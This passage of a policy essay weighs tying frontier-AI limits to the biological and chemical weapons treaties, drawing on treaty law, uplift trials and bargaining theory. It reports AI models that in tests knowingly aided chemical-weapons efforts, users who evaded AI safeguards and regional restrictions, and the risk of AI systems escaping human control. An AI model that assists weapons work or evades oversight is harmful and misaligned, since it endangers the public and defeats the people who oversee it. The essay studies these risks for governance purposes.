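# Bundling AI controls with biological and chemical weapons regimes

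## What would be tied to what?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC) ban biological and chemical weapons outright. No treaty yet sets comparable limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Governments that want such limits could try to attach them to the two weapons treaties, which almost every state has joined, or negotiate a separate agreement on AI.

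The idea of attaching AI controls to the biological and chemical weapons regimes starts from an overlap in subject. An AI system that helps a virologist with ordinary research may also help someone who wants a weapon. In August 2026 Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened a session by pointing to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' daily reports from the meeting, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Whether that overlap justifies a joint negotiation depends as much on bargaining as on biology. Negotiation scholars call it *linkage* when states make progress on one issue depend on progress or conduct on another. *Bundling* is a form of linkage in which states put several issues into one negotiation,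 agreement or institution.

### The two treaties

Parties to the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological or toxin weapons, and never to help anyone else obtain them. (Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as ricin from castor beans.) Each party must also take the national measures needed to prevent these activities on its territory, including by companies and private laboratories. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties and four states that have signed but not ratified the treaty, including Egypt and Syria. Israel has not signed. The treaty has only 15 articles and no verification system (agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, for checking that members comply).

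BWC members review the treaty at a conference about every five years and meet annually in between. They decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects. This applies even to procedural matters. When 119 delegations met in Geneva in December 2025, they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The report lists six people who served the meeting: a chief, three political affairs officers, an associate officer and an intern, all from the Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office in Geneva that looks after the convention.

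Since the 2022 review conference, a Working Group of BWC members has been drafting proposals to strengthen the treaty on seven topics, from scientific developments to compliance and verification. Its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. That leaves five negotiating days before the group reports to the next review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

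The CWC bans the same range of activities for chemical weapons, expressly bans their use, and obliges its parties to destroy any stocks and production plants they own. More than 190 states belong. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt and North Korea have stayed out. Unlike the BWC, the CWC has a standing organisation to run it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* gives the OPCW three organs. All members meet each year in the Conference of the States Parties, where each has one vote. They elect a 41-seat Executive Council, whose seats the treaty divides by region, with some preference for countries that have large chemical industries. A Technical Secretariat does the daily work, including inspections. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the Conference, reports that 210 inspections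 are planned at industrial sites for 2026.

Members of the OPCW look for consensus too, but they can act without it. If the Conference cannot agree, its chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps seeking agreement, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide a matter of substance. They have used this power on contested questions, as in 2018, when they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those behind chemical attacks in Syria, over the fierce opposition of Russia, Syria and Iran, as The News' *World powers agree to give chemical watchdog teeth in Syria* reported. In the Executive Council, 28 of the 41 members can decide a matter of substance, although the council has generally worked by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*. A single government can block a decision of the BWC's members, whereas at the OPCW it usually needs allies to do so.

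### Banning a purpose

Both treaties ban agents according to why someone holds them, whatever the technology, so neither depends on a list of forbidden substances. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Under the CWC's definition, published by the OPCW, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty allows and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The allowed purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement.

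Chlorine is very widely used in industry, and attackers have also used it as a weapon, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes. Under the CWC, chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army buys it to fill bombs, but not if a waterworks keeps it to disinfect drinking water. The army breaks the treaty when it acquires the gas, before it has dropped any bombs. This holds even though chlorine is not in the CWC's schedules, the lists of chemicals that guide declarations and inspections. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the ban covers any chemical intended for weapons purposes.

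The BWC applies the same test to germs and toxins, prohibiting types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". According to Goldblat's legal commentary, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997), the negotiators took "prophylactic" to include diagnosis, therapy and immunisation, and "protective" to include masks, air filters and detectors. They did not intend either word to let a state keep agents for retaliation or deterrence. The ban covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so it applies equally to a laboratory that synthesises a toxin and one that extracts it from a plant. Toxins are also chemicals, so both conventions cover them.

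The general-purpose criterion makes it possible to argue that the conventions already cover weapons work done with AI, because the criterion does not depend on how a person designed the biological or chemical agent.

### What a limit on frontier AI could be

Frontier AI limits are binding restrictions on the most capable AI systems. They could apply to training, computing power, capabilities, release or use, and current proposals differ considerably in what they would restrict.

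Some proposals would base AI controls on the number of calculations that specialised chips perform to train a model. This total, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name thresholds. Their outright prohibitions start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, at 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would monitor training from 10²² FLOP upwards, estimates that a run of that size takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, the same chips would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and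 about 1,900 years to reach 10²⁷.

The drafters of that treaty use computing power as a stand-in for what a finished system can do, which they would rather regulate directly. A capability threshold would apply once a system could, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes rules for whichever systems are the most capable at the time from rules for every system above a fixed level, and predicts that verification will be much easier if only the most capable systems matter. James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), doubts that anyone understands AI well enough yet to write a durable threshold. He contrasts AI with missiles, which an existing export-control arrangement can restrict according to payload and range.

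A government could instead let developers build powerful systems on condition that they take precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous knowledge before release or guarding it against theft. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

Bans on particular uses of AI are narrower and need not limit the size or ability of any model. In September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a ban on AI bioweapons to the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*).

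How much an AI agreement would overlap with the weapons treaties depends on what it limits. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons work would fall entirely within the subject of the Biological Weapons Convention. A cap on training compute would apply to models that can write software or prove theorems as well as those trained on virology, and most of the activity it restricted would be unrelated to biological or chemical weapons.

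### Five ways of joining them

The lightest option is a declaration by members of the BWC or the CWC stating that the existing ban covers weapons work that uses AI. BWC review conferences have already added a series of understandings that interpret or define the treaty's provisions, and UNODA notes that the Implementation Support Unit keeps an updated record of them. OPCW members similarly voted in 2021 to adopt an "Understanding" about chemicals that act on the central nervous system, at the session that The Trench's *OPCW* covers.

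A declaration is attractive because it doesn't require reopening the treaty, which many governments dislike doing. Goldblat describes their resistance to an Iranian proposal to add an explicit ban on use to the BWC, which came partly from fear that other provisions would be renegotiated too. He thinks a solemn declaration by all parties would be less objectionable. But a declaration can only clarify an existing prohibition, so it could not set a ceiling on training compute.

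Adding new duties to a convention requires an amendment or a protocol. An amendment changes the convention itself, while a protocol is a supplementary treaty attached to it that normally binds only the states that join. Lewis, writing for CEPA, would amend existing non-proliferation agreements to deal with AI's effect on weapons, and he thinks states may never need an agreement specifically for AI.

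The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have very different rules for amendment. A BWC amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties have accepted it, but only for the states that accept, so members could end up with two different sets of duties. A CWC amendment binds every member, including those that abstained, but under *Article XV* a single negative vote defeats it, and every state that voted in favour must ratify it before it enters into force. An easier procedure for changing the CWC's annexes can end in a two-thirds vote, but it covers only administrative and technical matters, and a cap on AI training would be unlikely to qualify.

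In a package, governments negotiate AI limits and weapons controls together and accept or reject the result as a whole. The result could be one treaty or several texts that must all be adopted together. The BWC Working Group already negotiates its seven topics in roughly this way. According to CBW Events, its delegates approve paragraphs *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree on the entire report, and no state has to stand by anything it approved if the report fails. If governments added AI limits to that process, they would have an eighth topic, and agreement on the other seven would depend on agreement on AI.

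Under conditionality, the treaties stay separate, but a state may join or benefit from one agreement only if it also accepts another. For instance, an AI agreement might offer access to advanced chips only to members that also belong to the BWC and the CWC. Conversely, a new protocol on biological inspections might admit only states that have accepted limits on AI.

Governments could also conclude separate agreements that refer to each other. An AI treaty might confirm that its members' duties under the BWC and the CWC continue, or arrange for the bodies that serve the treaties to exchange information. The BWC refers in this way to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological and chemical weapons in war. The BWC does not expressly ban use, but its Article VIII leaves the Protocol's obligations in force. Goldblat points out that this arrangement has gaps, because a party to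 the BWC is not necessarily a party to the Protocol, and some states had joined the Protocol with reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind. The BWC did not cancel those reservations.

Amendments, protocols and packages fully count as bundling. Conditionality counts as linkage but not as bundling. Agreements that only refer to each other may involve no linkage, because each could go ahead if the other failed. A declaration is harder to classify because its sponsors would use the weapons treaty's own meetings but would add little that states could trade against anything else.

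Governments would be bundling AI controls with chemical weapons controls only if they gave the AI work to the OPCW itself or put both subjects into one negotiation. Copying a treaty's design is not bundling, though discussions of AI treaties can easily confuse the two. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, a US–Soviet agreement on nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest existing agreement to the kind it examines. It highlights that treaty's detailed technical requirements, its 15-year term and its withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The BWC has a withdrawal clause in nearly the same words, but this does not tie biological weapons controls to nuclear ones. Governments could likewise model an AI agency's council and inspectorate closely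 on the OPCW's without asking chemical weapons negotiators for anything.

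## How much of the frontier AI problem do the weapons treaties already cover?

AI affects biological and chemical weapons, but the weapons treaties cover less of the frontier AI problem than that connection suggests. The treaties regulate weapons and the people who make them, while most proposals for frontier AI limits regulate models and chips. The extent of the overlap matters because a government has a stronger case for combining two negotiations if their subjects affect each other (substantive linkage) than if it combines them only for bargaining advantage (tactical linkage).

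### Making a banned weapon with AI

Under the general-purpose criterion, a state that uses AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon breaks the relevant treaty. Marc-Michael Blum says this explicitly about the CWC in his chapter on chemical weapons in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025).

Design work on a computer can already count as development. Blum recounts a thought experiment, published in 2022, in which a drug company working with a Swiss government laboratory and King's College London used its drug-discovery model to search for highly toxic molecules. The model produced 40,000 candidates, some predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The researchers kept the list secret and were trying to warn of a danger, a purpose the CWC does not forbid. A military laboratory that ran the same search to choose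 its next nerve agent would be developing a chemical weapon.

The boundary is harder to place in biology. The BWC bans developing biological weapons but does not mention research, so a government could do computer-based design for a long time, describing it as disease research, before it did anything that was plainly development.

Inspectors might also find such a programme late. Blum expects the CWC's verification tools to work best once a state has to fill munitions, store them and train troops. A state that makes only a few grams or kilograms for an assassination leaves far less to find, and it could hide the design work in a shell company that claims to use AI to develop medicines.

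### What the treaties leave alone

Neither convention prohibits a company from training a very capable general-purpose model if the company does not intend to make a weapon. The conventions cover some equipment as well as germs and poisons, but only equipment designed for using them as weapons. Software written to steer a drone that sprays nerve agent might qualify, but a chatbot that answers questions about tax law, cooking and virology would not. The general-purpose criterion favours the developer here because the developer's purpose is peaceful.

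The same is true when a company publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter the model. Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, stress in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that nobody can reverse such a release. The CWC forbids its parties to assist anyone, in any way, with a prohibited activity, and a lawyer might argue that a government gave such assistance by permitting a dangerous release. The argument looks weak, because assistance usually implies some knowledge of the weapons work in question and the clause binds governments, not companies.

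Neither treaty requires a developer to test a model for dangerous knowledge, filter its answers or report suspicious users. Companies do some of this voluntarily, with uneven results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that resold access to AI models. Its operators used a competitor's more permissive model for the biology questions that Anthropic's model, Claude, would refuse. One company's safeguards give limited protection if its rivals are laxer, and no treaty sets a minimum standard for all of them.

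The conventions don't cover computing power either. OPCW inspectors check chemicals and plants, and governments don't have to declare their AI chips to them. Some of the AI tools most relevant to weapons need very little computing. According to Chaudhry and Klein, the search that found 40,000 toxic molecules took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, far below the lowest training threshold in the AI treaty proposals. Chaudhry and Klein wanted the United States to fill these gaps with domestic law: compulsory evaluations, limits on releasing weights, registration of large training runs and clearer liability for developers.

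### Individuals, companies and Resolution 1540

Both conventions bind governments directly and everyone else through national law. The CWC requires each party to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty bans states from doing, to back this with criminal penalties, and to apply those penalties to its citizens abroad. The BWC's equivalent duty, to "prohibit and prevent", is less detailed, but a government could cite it to justify rules for AI developers, such as compulsory testing. The treaty doesn't require this reading, and other governments may not adopt it.

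Blum describes a German case from 2018 that shows where national law would have to do more. A supporter of Islamic State with no laboratory experience made small amounts of ricin by following instructions that contacts in Tunisia had sent him on a messaging platform. The authorities arrested him before he attacked anyone. Blum thinks an AI system trained on internet data could in principle have given him similar instructions, and his own conduct would have been equally criminal. But a human adviser who knows the plan is an accomplice, whereas a company whose chatbot answers the same questions without any employee knowing probably isn't, unless national law makes it liable.

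In 2004 the UN Security Council supplemented the treaties with Resolution 1540, which deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors (people or organisations acting without a state's lawful authority). It binds every UN member, including Israel and Egypt, which are parties to neither the BWC nor the CWC. Governments must not support non-state actors who seek these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring or using the weapons, and against assisting or financing anyone who tries. They must also control "related materials" through physical security, border checks and export controls.

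The "related materials" that states must guard under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 include technology on a government's national control list. A government that listed the weights of certain AI models would therefore arguably have a duty to guard them. This gives AI controls a legal basis without a new treaty, but a fairly weak one, because each government writes its own list and the Security Council committee that monitors the resolution has no inspectors and depends heavily on what governments report. The resolution also doesn't limit what states themselves do with AI.

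### Viruses designed by AI

The AI-designed viruses that made news in August 2026 infect bacteria, not people, animals or plants. A team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed them with Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The researchers generated thousands of candidate genomes and selected nearly 300, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). They built 285, and 16 of those produced working viruses. Some of these killed bacteria better than the natural virus used for comparison, and a mixture of them worked on bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

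The experiment is good evidence that AI can write a complete working genome for a simple virus, but much weaker evidence about viruses that infect people, which the team did not attempt. In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported that the team thinks existing safety frameworks can be adapted, and that developers can reduce the risk by leaving sensitive viral sequences out of the training data (张 (2026), in *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视*). Governments could adopt all these measures without limiting general-purpose AI.

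### Misuse that Anthropic disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological work with possible weapons uses. The cases involved experiments meant to change how a mosquito-borne virus spreads and evades immunity, a study of how bird flu adapts to mammals, a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two computer-based projects on venoms and toxins. The users were in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and they reached it by routes that hid their locations.

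The amount of help varied. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests it first investigated, which were about the mosquito-borne virus. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the entire grant application in about an hour. The toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

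The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling". Anthropic was more guarded, and did not allege that the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as a sign of an imminent threat. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

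None of the five cases clearly breaks the BWC or the CWC, since each project could have served medicine or public health. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably tell what a user intends in such highly technical work. A government applying the general-purpose criterion would face the same difficulty, usually with less information. Anthropic could read the drafts, and in one of the toxin cases it could see the researcher asking Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in official progress reports. Neither convention requires an AI company to pass on such knowledge. Anthropic chose to share some of its findings with authorities, and it banned the users for breaking its own rules.

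### Whether models help novices

Anthropic's cases show that scientists want to use AI for sensitive work, but the cases can't show how much difference AI makes. Researchers measure that in *uplift* trials, which compare people who have AI with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks were safe in themselves but together modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet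 group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

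The result is also becoming dated. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They found that models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice held the novices back, as well as poor lab skills, repeating the trial with current models could produce a different result. In a companion article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of practical experience.

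AI already helps novices substantially with biosecurity-related tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of such tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible. The models often scored higher working alone than the novices did using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, the tasks were questions and design exercises that did not require participants to make anything.

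Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer but much smaller trial. The AI company tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did. Reviewers checked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The result was not statistically significant, the trial covered only one virus, and no one tested the plans in a laboratory. Because both groups had AI, the trial could measure only what Beam would add to the help Kimi K3 already gives.

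The results of earlier trials also vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial with 30 experts that found no significant benefit from Claude 3. It also lists one that measured a gain of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

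Most of the trials involve untrained individuals, to whom the conventions apply only through national law and Resolution 1540. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had training and laboratories, and some had state support, which makes them much closer to the people the BWC's drafters had in mind. No published trial has measured how much AI helps such scientists with laboratory work.

Evidence on chemical weapons is thinner. In January 2025, Blum knew of no public study of the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its models had, in some tests, knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways", according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026).

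### Scientists who are less worried

*AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MIT Technology Review Japan, 2026) reports that quite a few scientists think present measures are enough. Jason Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species, names two of these sceptics, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both know AI and have experience designing synthetic viruses. He finds them complacent, since AI already lets moderately skilled people change what existing viruses do. But he also rejects the fear of an AI-invented supervirus (Kaelber, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). He argues that AI cannot yet invent a virus from nothing and that an attacker still needs supplies that only the biology industry provides. He would therefore build biodefence mainly around stopping pandemics of known viruses.

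Kaelber also doubts that slowing frontier models or guarding them better would hold off biological threats the way it might hold off cyberattacks. He distinguishes the most important biological design tools from the chatbots most people use, and the Evo models and the toxic-molecule search fit his view. If he is right, a treaty could cap general-purpose AI strictly and still miss some of the software that matters most for biological weapons.

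Specialists who take the danger seriously disagree about when to act. Blum would draft new rules but wait to apply them until the risks and benefits are clearer. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layers of defence in place before anyone proves that AI-enabled weapons work. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that any measures to strengthen the BWC must cover risks from AI.

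### Risks that involve no germs or poisons

Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of misuse, and only biological misuse falls within the subject of the two conventions. The others are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons and the covert copying of Anthropic's models. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to rebuild its hacking tools automatically whenever security software detected them. The conventions do not cover such attacks. They might apply if hackers broke into a chemical plant to release a poisonous gas, though even that is debatable.

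Loss of control is the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. The superintelligence treaty described earlier is meant to stop anyone from building such a system. An uncontrolled system might use a biological weapon, and the BWC's duty to prevent applies even if the maker is not human. But that duty would cover only one of the many ways such a system could do harm, and it would not limit the system itself.

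Concentration of power means a government, company or small group using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Anthropic found people using Claude to build surveillance systems that identify and monitor dissidents. A state could do this on any scale without breaching the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention.

There is still a factual reason to consider these dangers together with the biological one. Anthropic's research on copied models suggests that general reasoning ability carries over. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when those answers contain little about either subject. A limit on general capability would therefore reduce several risks at once, including part of the biological one. But a government worried mainly about loss of control would gain very little from an agreement that covered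 only AI-assisted weapons. A government worried mainly about biological weapons already has most of the prohibition it needs and mainly lacks the means to enforce it.

| Risk | What the BWC and CWC cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A state makes a biological or chemical weapon with AI | Full prohibition | The BWC has no inspections; the CWC's may find a programme late |
| An individual or group does so | States must outlaw it; Resolution 1540 binds all UN members | Enforcement varies by country; the AI supplier's liability is unclear |
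| A company trains or releases a model that could help | No direct rule | Testing, safeguards, weights and computing power |
| Cyberattack | Nothing, except perhaps the deliberate release of toxic chemicals | Almost everything |
| Loss of control | Only a duty to prevent biological weapons, whoever makes them | The AI system itself |
| Concentration of power | Nothing | Everything |

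## When does adding an issue make agreement easier, and when harder?

A government worried mainly about biological weapons wants inspections, and one worried mainly about losing control of AI wants limits on AI. If each cares much less about the other's concern, they can trade, each accepting a restriction it would otherwise refuse. Economists and political scientists have studied such exchanges since the 1970s, mostly as they apply to trade and pollution. They have found that adding an issue can save a failing negotiation but can also prevent a deal that states would otherwise have made.

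*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) summarises three uses of linkage that the economist Giovanni Maggi distinguished in a 2016 survey. In *negotiation linkage*, governments settle several issues in a single bargain. In *enforcement linkage*, they punish a breach on one issue with penalties on another. In *participation linkage*, they use one agreement's benefits, or the threat of losing them, to draw states into a second agreement. The trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) are an example of negotiation linkage, because governments decided at the outset that members must accept most of the resulting agreements as a whole. The European Union uses participation linkage when it gives extra tariff cuts to vulnerable countries that ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment.

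### Trading one concession for another

Most of the well-known attempts at linkage in the 1970s looked like power politics. A country that dominated one area, or held a veto there, tried to use that position to win something in another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, pointed out a second motive, mutual gain. By trading concessions across issues, states can reach agreements that leave all of them better off and that they could not have reached by negotiating each issue separately.

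Suppose two states, A and B, are considering inspections for biological weapons and a limit on frontier AI. Each state values a deal by how much it expects to gain or lose compared with no agreement, and refuses any deal that leaves it worse off. Inspections are worth +3 to A, which fears a secret weapons programme, and −1 to B, which fears for its companies' trade secrets. The AI limit is worth −1 to A and +3 to B. If they negotiate the issues separately, B blocks inspections and A blocks the AI limit. If they negotiate them together, each state gets 3 − 1 = +2, and both accept.

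A could get the same result by paying B more than 1 and less than 3 to accept inspections, and both would gain. But as Conconi notes, governments seldom pay each other cash for such things, so a concession on another issue replaces the payment. The exchange works only because A and B want different things. If both wanted inspections and both disliked the AI limit, neither would have a concession to offer the other.

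A second issue can also help each side learn what the other wants. When states discuss only one issue, each has good reason to exaggerate how much it cares, so the others learn little from what it says. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, uses a bargaining model to show that when states discuss two or more issues, they can sometimes communicate which matters more to them through statements alone. A government that puts inspections first is also admitting that it has more room to give way on AI, which makes the statement easier to believe.

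### How an extra issue can sink a deal

Now suppose that inspections are worth +2 to A and +1 to B, so both would accept them alone. The AI limit is worth −4 to A and +2 to B. The package is therefore worth −2 to A and +3 to B, and A refuses it. If B insists on both or nothing, both states lose the inspections they wanted. B could in principle pay A to accept the package, but the two states would do better to drop the AI limit, because together they gain 3 from inspections alone and only 1 from the package.

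If A lost only 1 from the AI limit, the package would give A +1 and B +3. A would rather have inspections alone, at +2, but it might accept the package if it believed B would otherwise leave the talks. B would then have used its veto over inspections to extract a concession on AI, which is the power politics Tollison and Willett meant. The threat is not entirely convincing, because B would also lose 1 if the talks failed, so A might refuse the package.

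| Example | Inspections (A, B) | AI limit (A, B) | Package (A, B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of concessions | +3, −1 | −1, +3 | +2, +2 | Only the package passes |
| Costly extra issue | +2, +1 | −4, +2 | −2, +3 | Inspections pass alone; the package fails |
| Use of a veto | +2, +1 | −1, +2 | +1, +3 | A may accept, but prefers inspections alone |

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) covers all these outcomes in one analysis. Adding or removing an issue can give one side an advantage. It can also create, enlarge, shrink or destroy the *zone of possible agreement*, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Sebenius applies the same reasoning to adding or removing parties. He also warns that negotiators may misjudge such moves, because issues interact in unforeseen ways and a larger negotiation requires more information. In the second example, B can undo the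 damage by dropping the AI limit from the negotiation, though this is harder if B has told its public that it will never sign one agreement without the other.

Real governments know their payoffs much less precisely than A and B do. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022) describes and extends a model by Ngo Van Long and colleagues in which states sign before they learn how each part of an agreement will turn out for them. A state that signs a combined agreement cannot later leave only half of it.

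Suppose inspections are certain to be worth +2 to A, while the AI limit is equally likely to be worth +3 or −5. With separate treaties, A keeps the inspections and leaves the AI treaty if it turns out badly, so it gets an average of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. With a combined treaty, A gets 5 if the AI limit turns out well. If it turns out badly, staying would be worth −3, so A leaves the whole treaty and gets nothing. Its average is then 2.5. But if the bad outcome were only −1, A would leave a separate AI treaty and stay in a combined one, which would still be worth +1. A combined treaty therefore keeps members in after small disappointments, but can lose them on every issue after a large one.

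Van Long and colleagues find that linkage beats separate agreements only if three conditions all hold. Vaaßen adds shocks that hit all the countries together, such as a general turn towards protectionism, and finds that they make linkage even less attractive. Both results matter for frontier AI because governments can hardly predict how much a limit on it would harm them ten years later, and a sudden advance could change that for all of them at once.

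### Whether the issues belong together

The examples so far treat inspections and AI limits as unconnected. The political scientist Ernst Haas, who discussed substantive and tactical linkage in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), argued that governments redefine which matters belong to a single issue when their knowledge and goals change. On this view, a substantive link between AI and biological weapons depends partly on whether experts agree about how much AI helps people make weapons, and so far they disagree.

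Negotiators can also package issues too early. Haas called the packaging "premature" in the Law of the Sea talks, where developing countries had pushed for one treaty on matters that had little in common except being on or under water. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes the passage and flatly rejects it. The disagreement is hard to settle because people can divide up the same subject in different ways. The political scientist Paul Poast, whose research on linkage is discussed below, thinks it debatable whether states could have dealt with shipping, fishing and seabed drilling in separate treaties. If they could not, combining them was more a necessity than a bargaining tactic.

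A practical test for a substantive link is whether a state could escape a commitment on one issue by changing its behaviour on the other. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, cites Brian Copeland's work on trade barriers. When governments agree to cut only tariffs, they tend to replace them with other barriers. The easier this substitution is, the less an agreement on tariffs alone achieves.

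By this test, AI and biological weapons are partly linked. If inspectors watched only laboratories, a weapons programme could move some of its incriminating work onto computers, so inspectors would have reason to ask about AI-assisted design too. A cap on training general-purpose models would miss some of the relevant design tools, so attaching such a cap to biological inspections would be a largely tactical link.

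### Keeping states to a joint deal

No world government enforces treaties, so an agreement lasts only if each member finds it worth keeping. Economists usually model this as a repeated game. A state that cheats makes a quick gain, *g*. The others then stop cooperating, and the state loses the future benefits of the agreement, *L*. It keeps its word if

*g* ≤ *L*.

*L* depends on how patient the state is. If cooperation is worth *c* a year, and the state values each year's benefits at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's, then *L* = *cδ*/(1 − *δ*). If *δ* = 0.75, *L* is three times *c*.

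Suppose such a state values cooperation on inspections at 2 a year and cooperation on AI at 1 a year, so that *L*₁ = 6 and *L*₂ = 3. It could gain 2 by cheating on inspections and 5 by cheating on AI. Under separate agreements it respects the inspections, because 2 is less than 6, and breaks the AI limit, because 5 is more than 3. Now suppose the members agree that a breach of either agreement ends cooperation on both. The state will then cheat on both or on neither, and it keeps its word if

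*g*₁ + *g*₂ ≤ *L*₁ + *L*₂.

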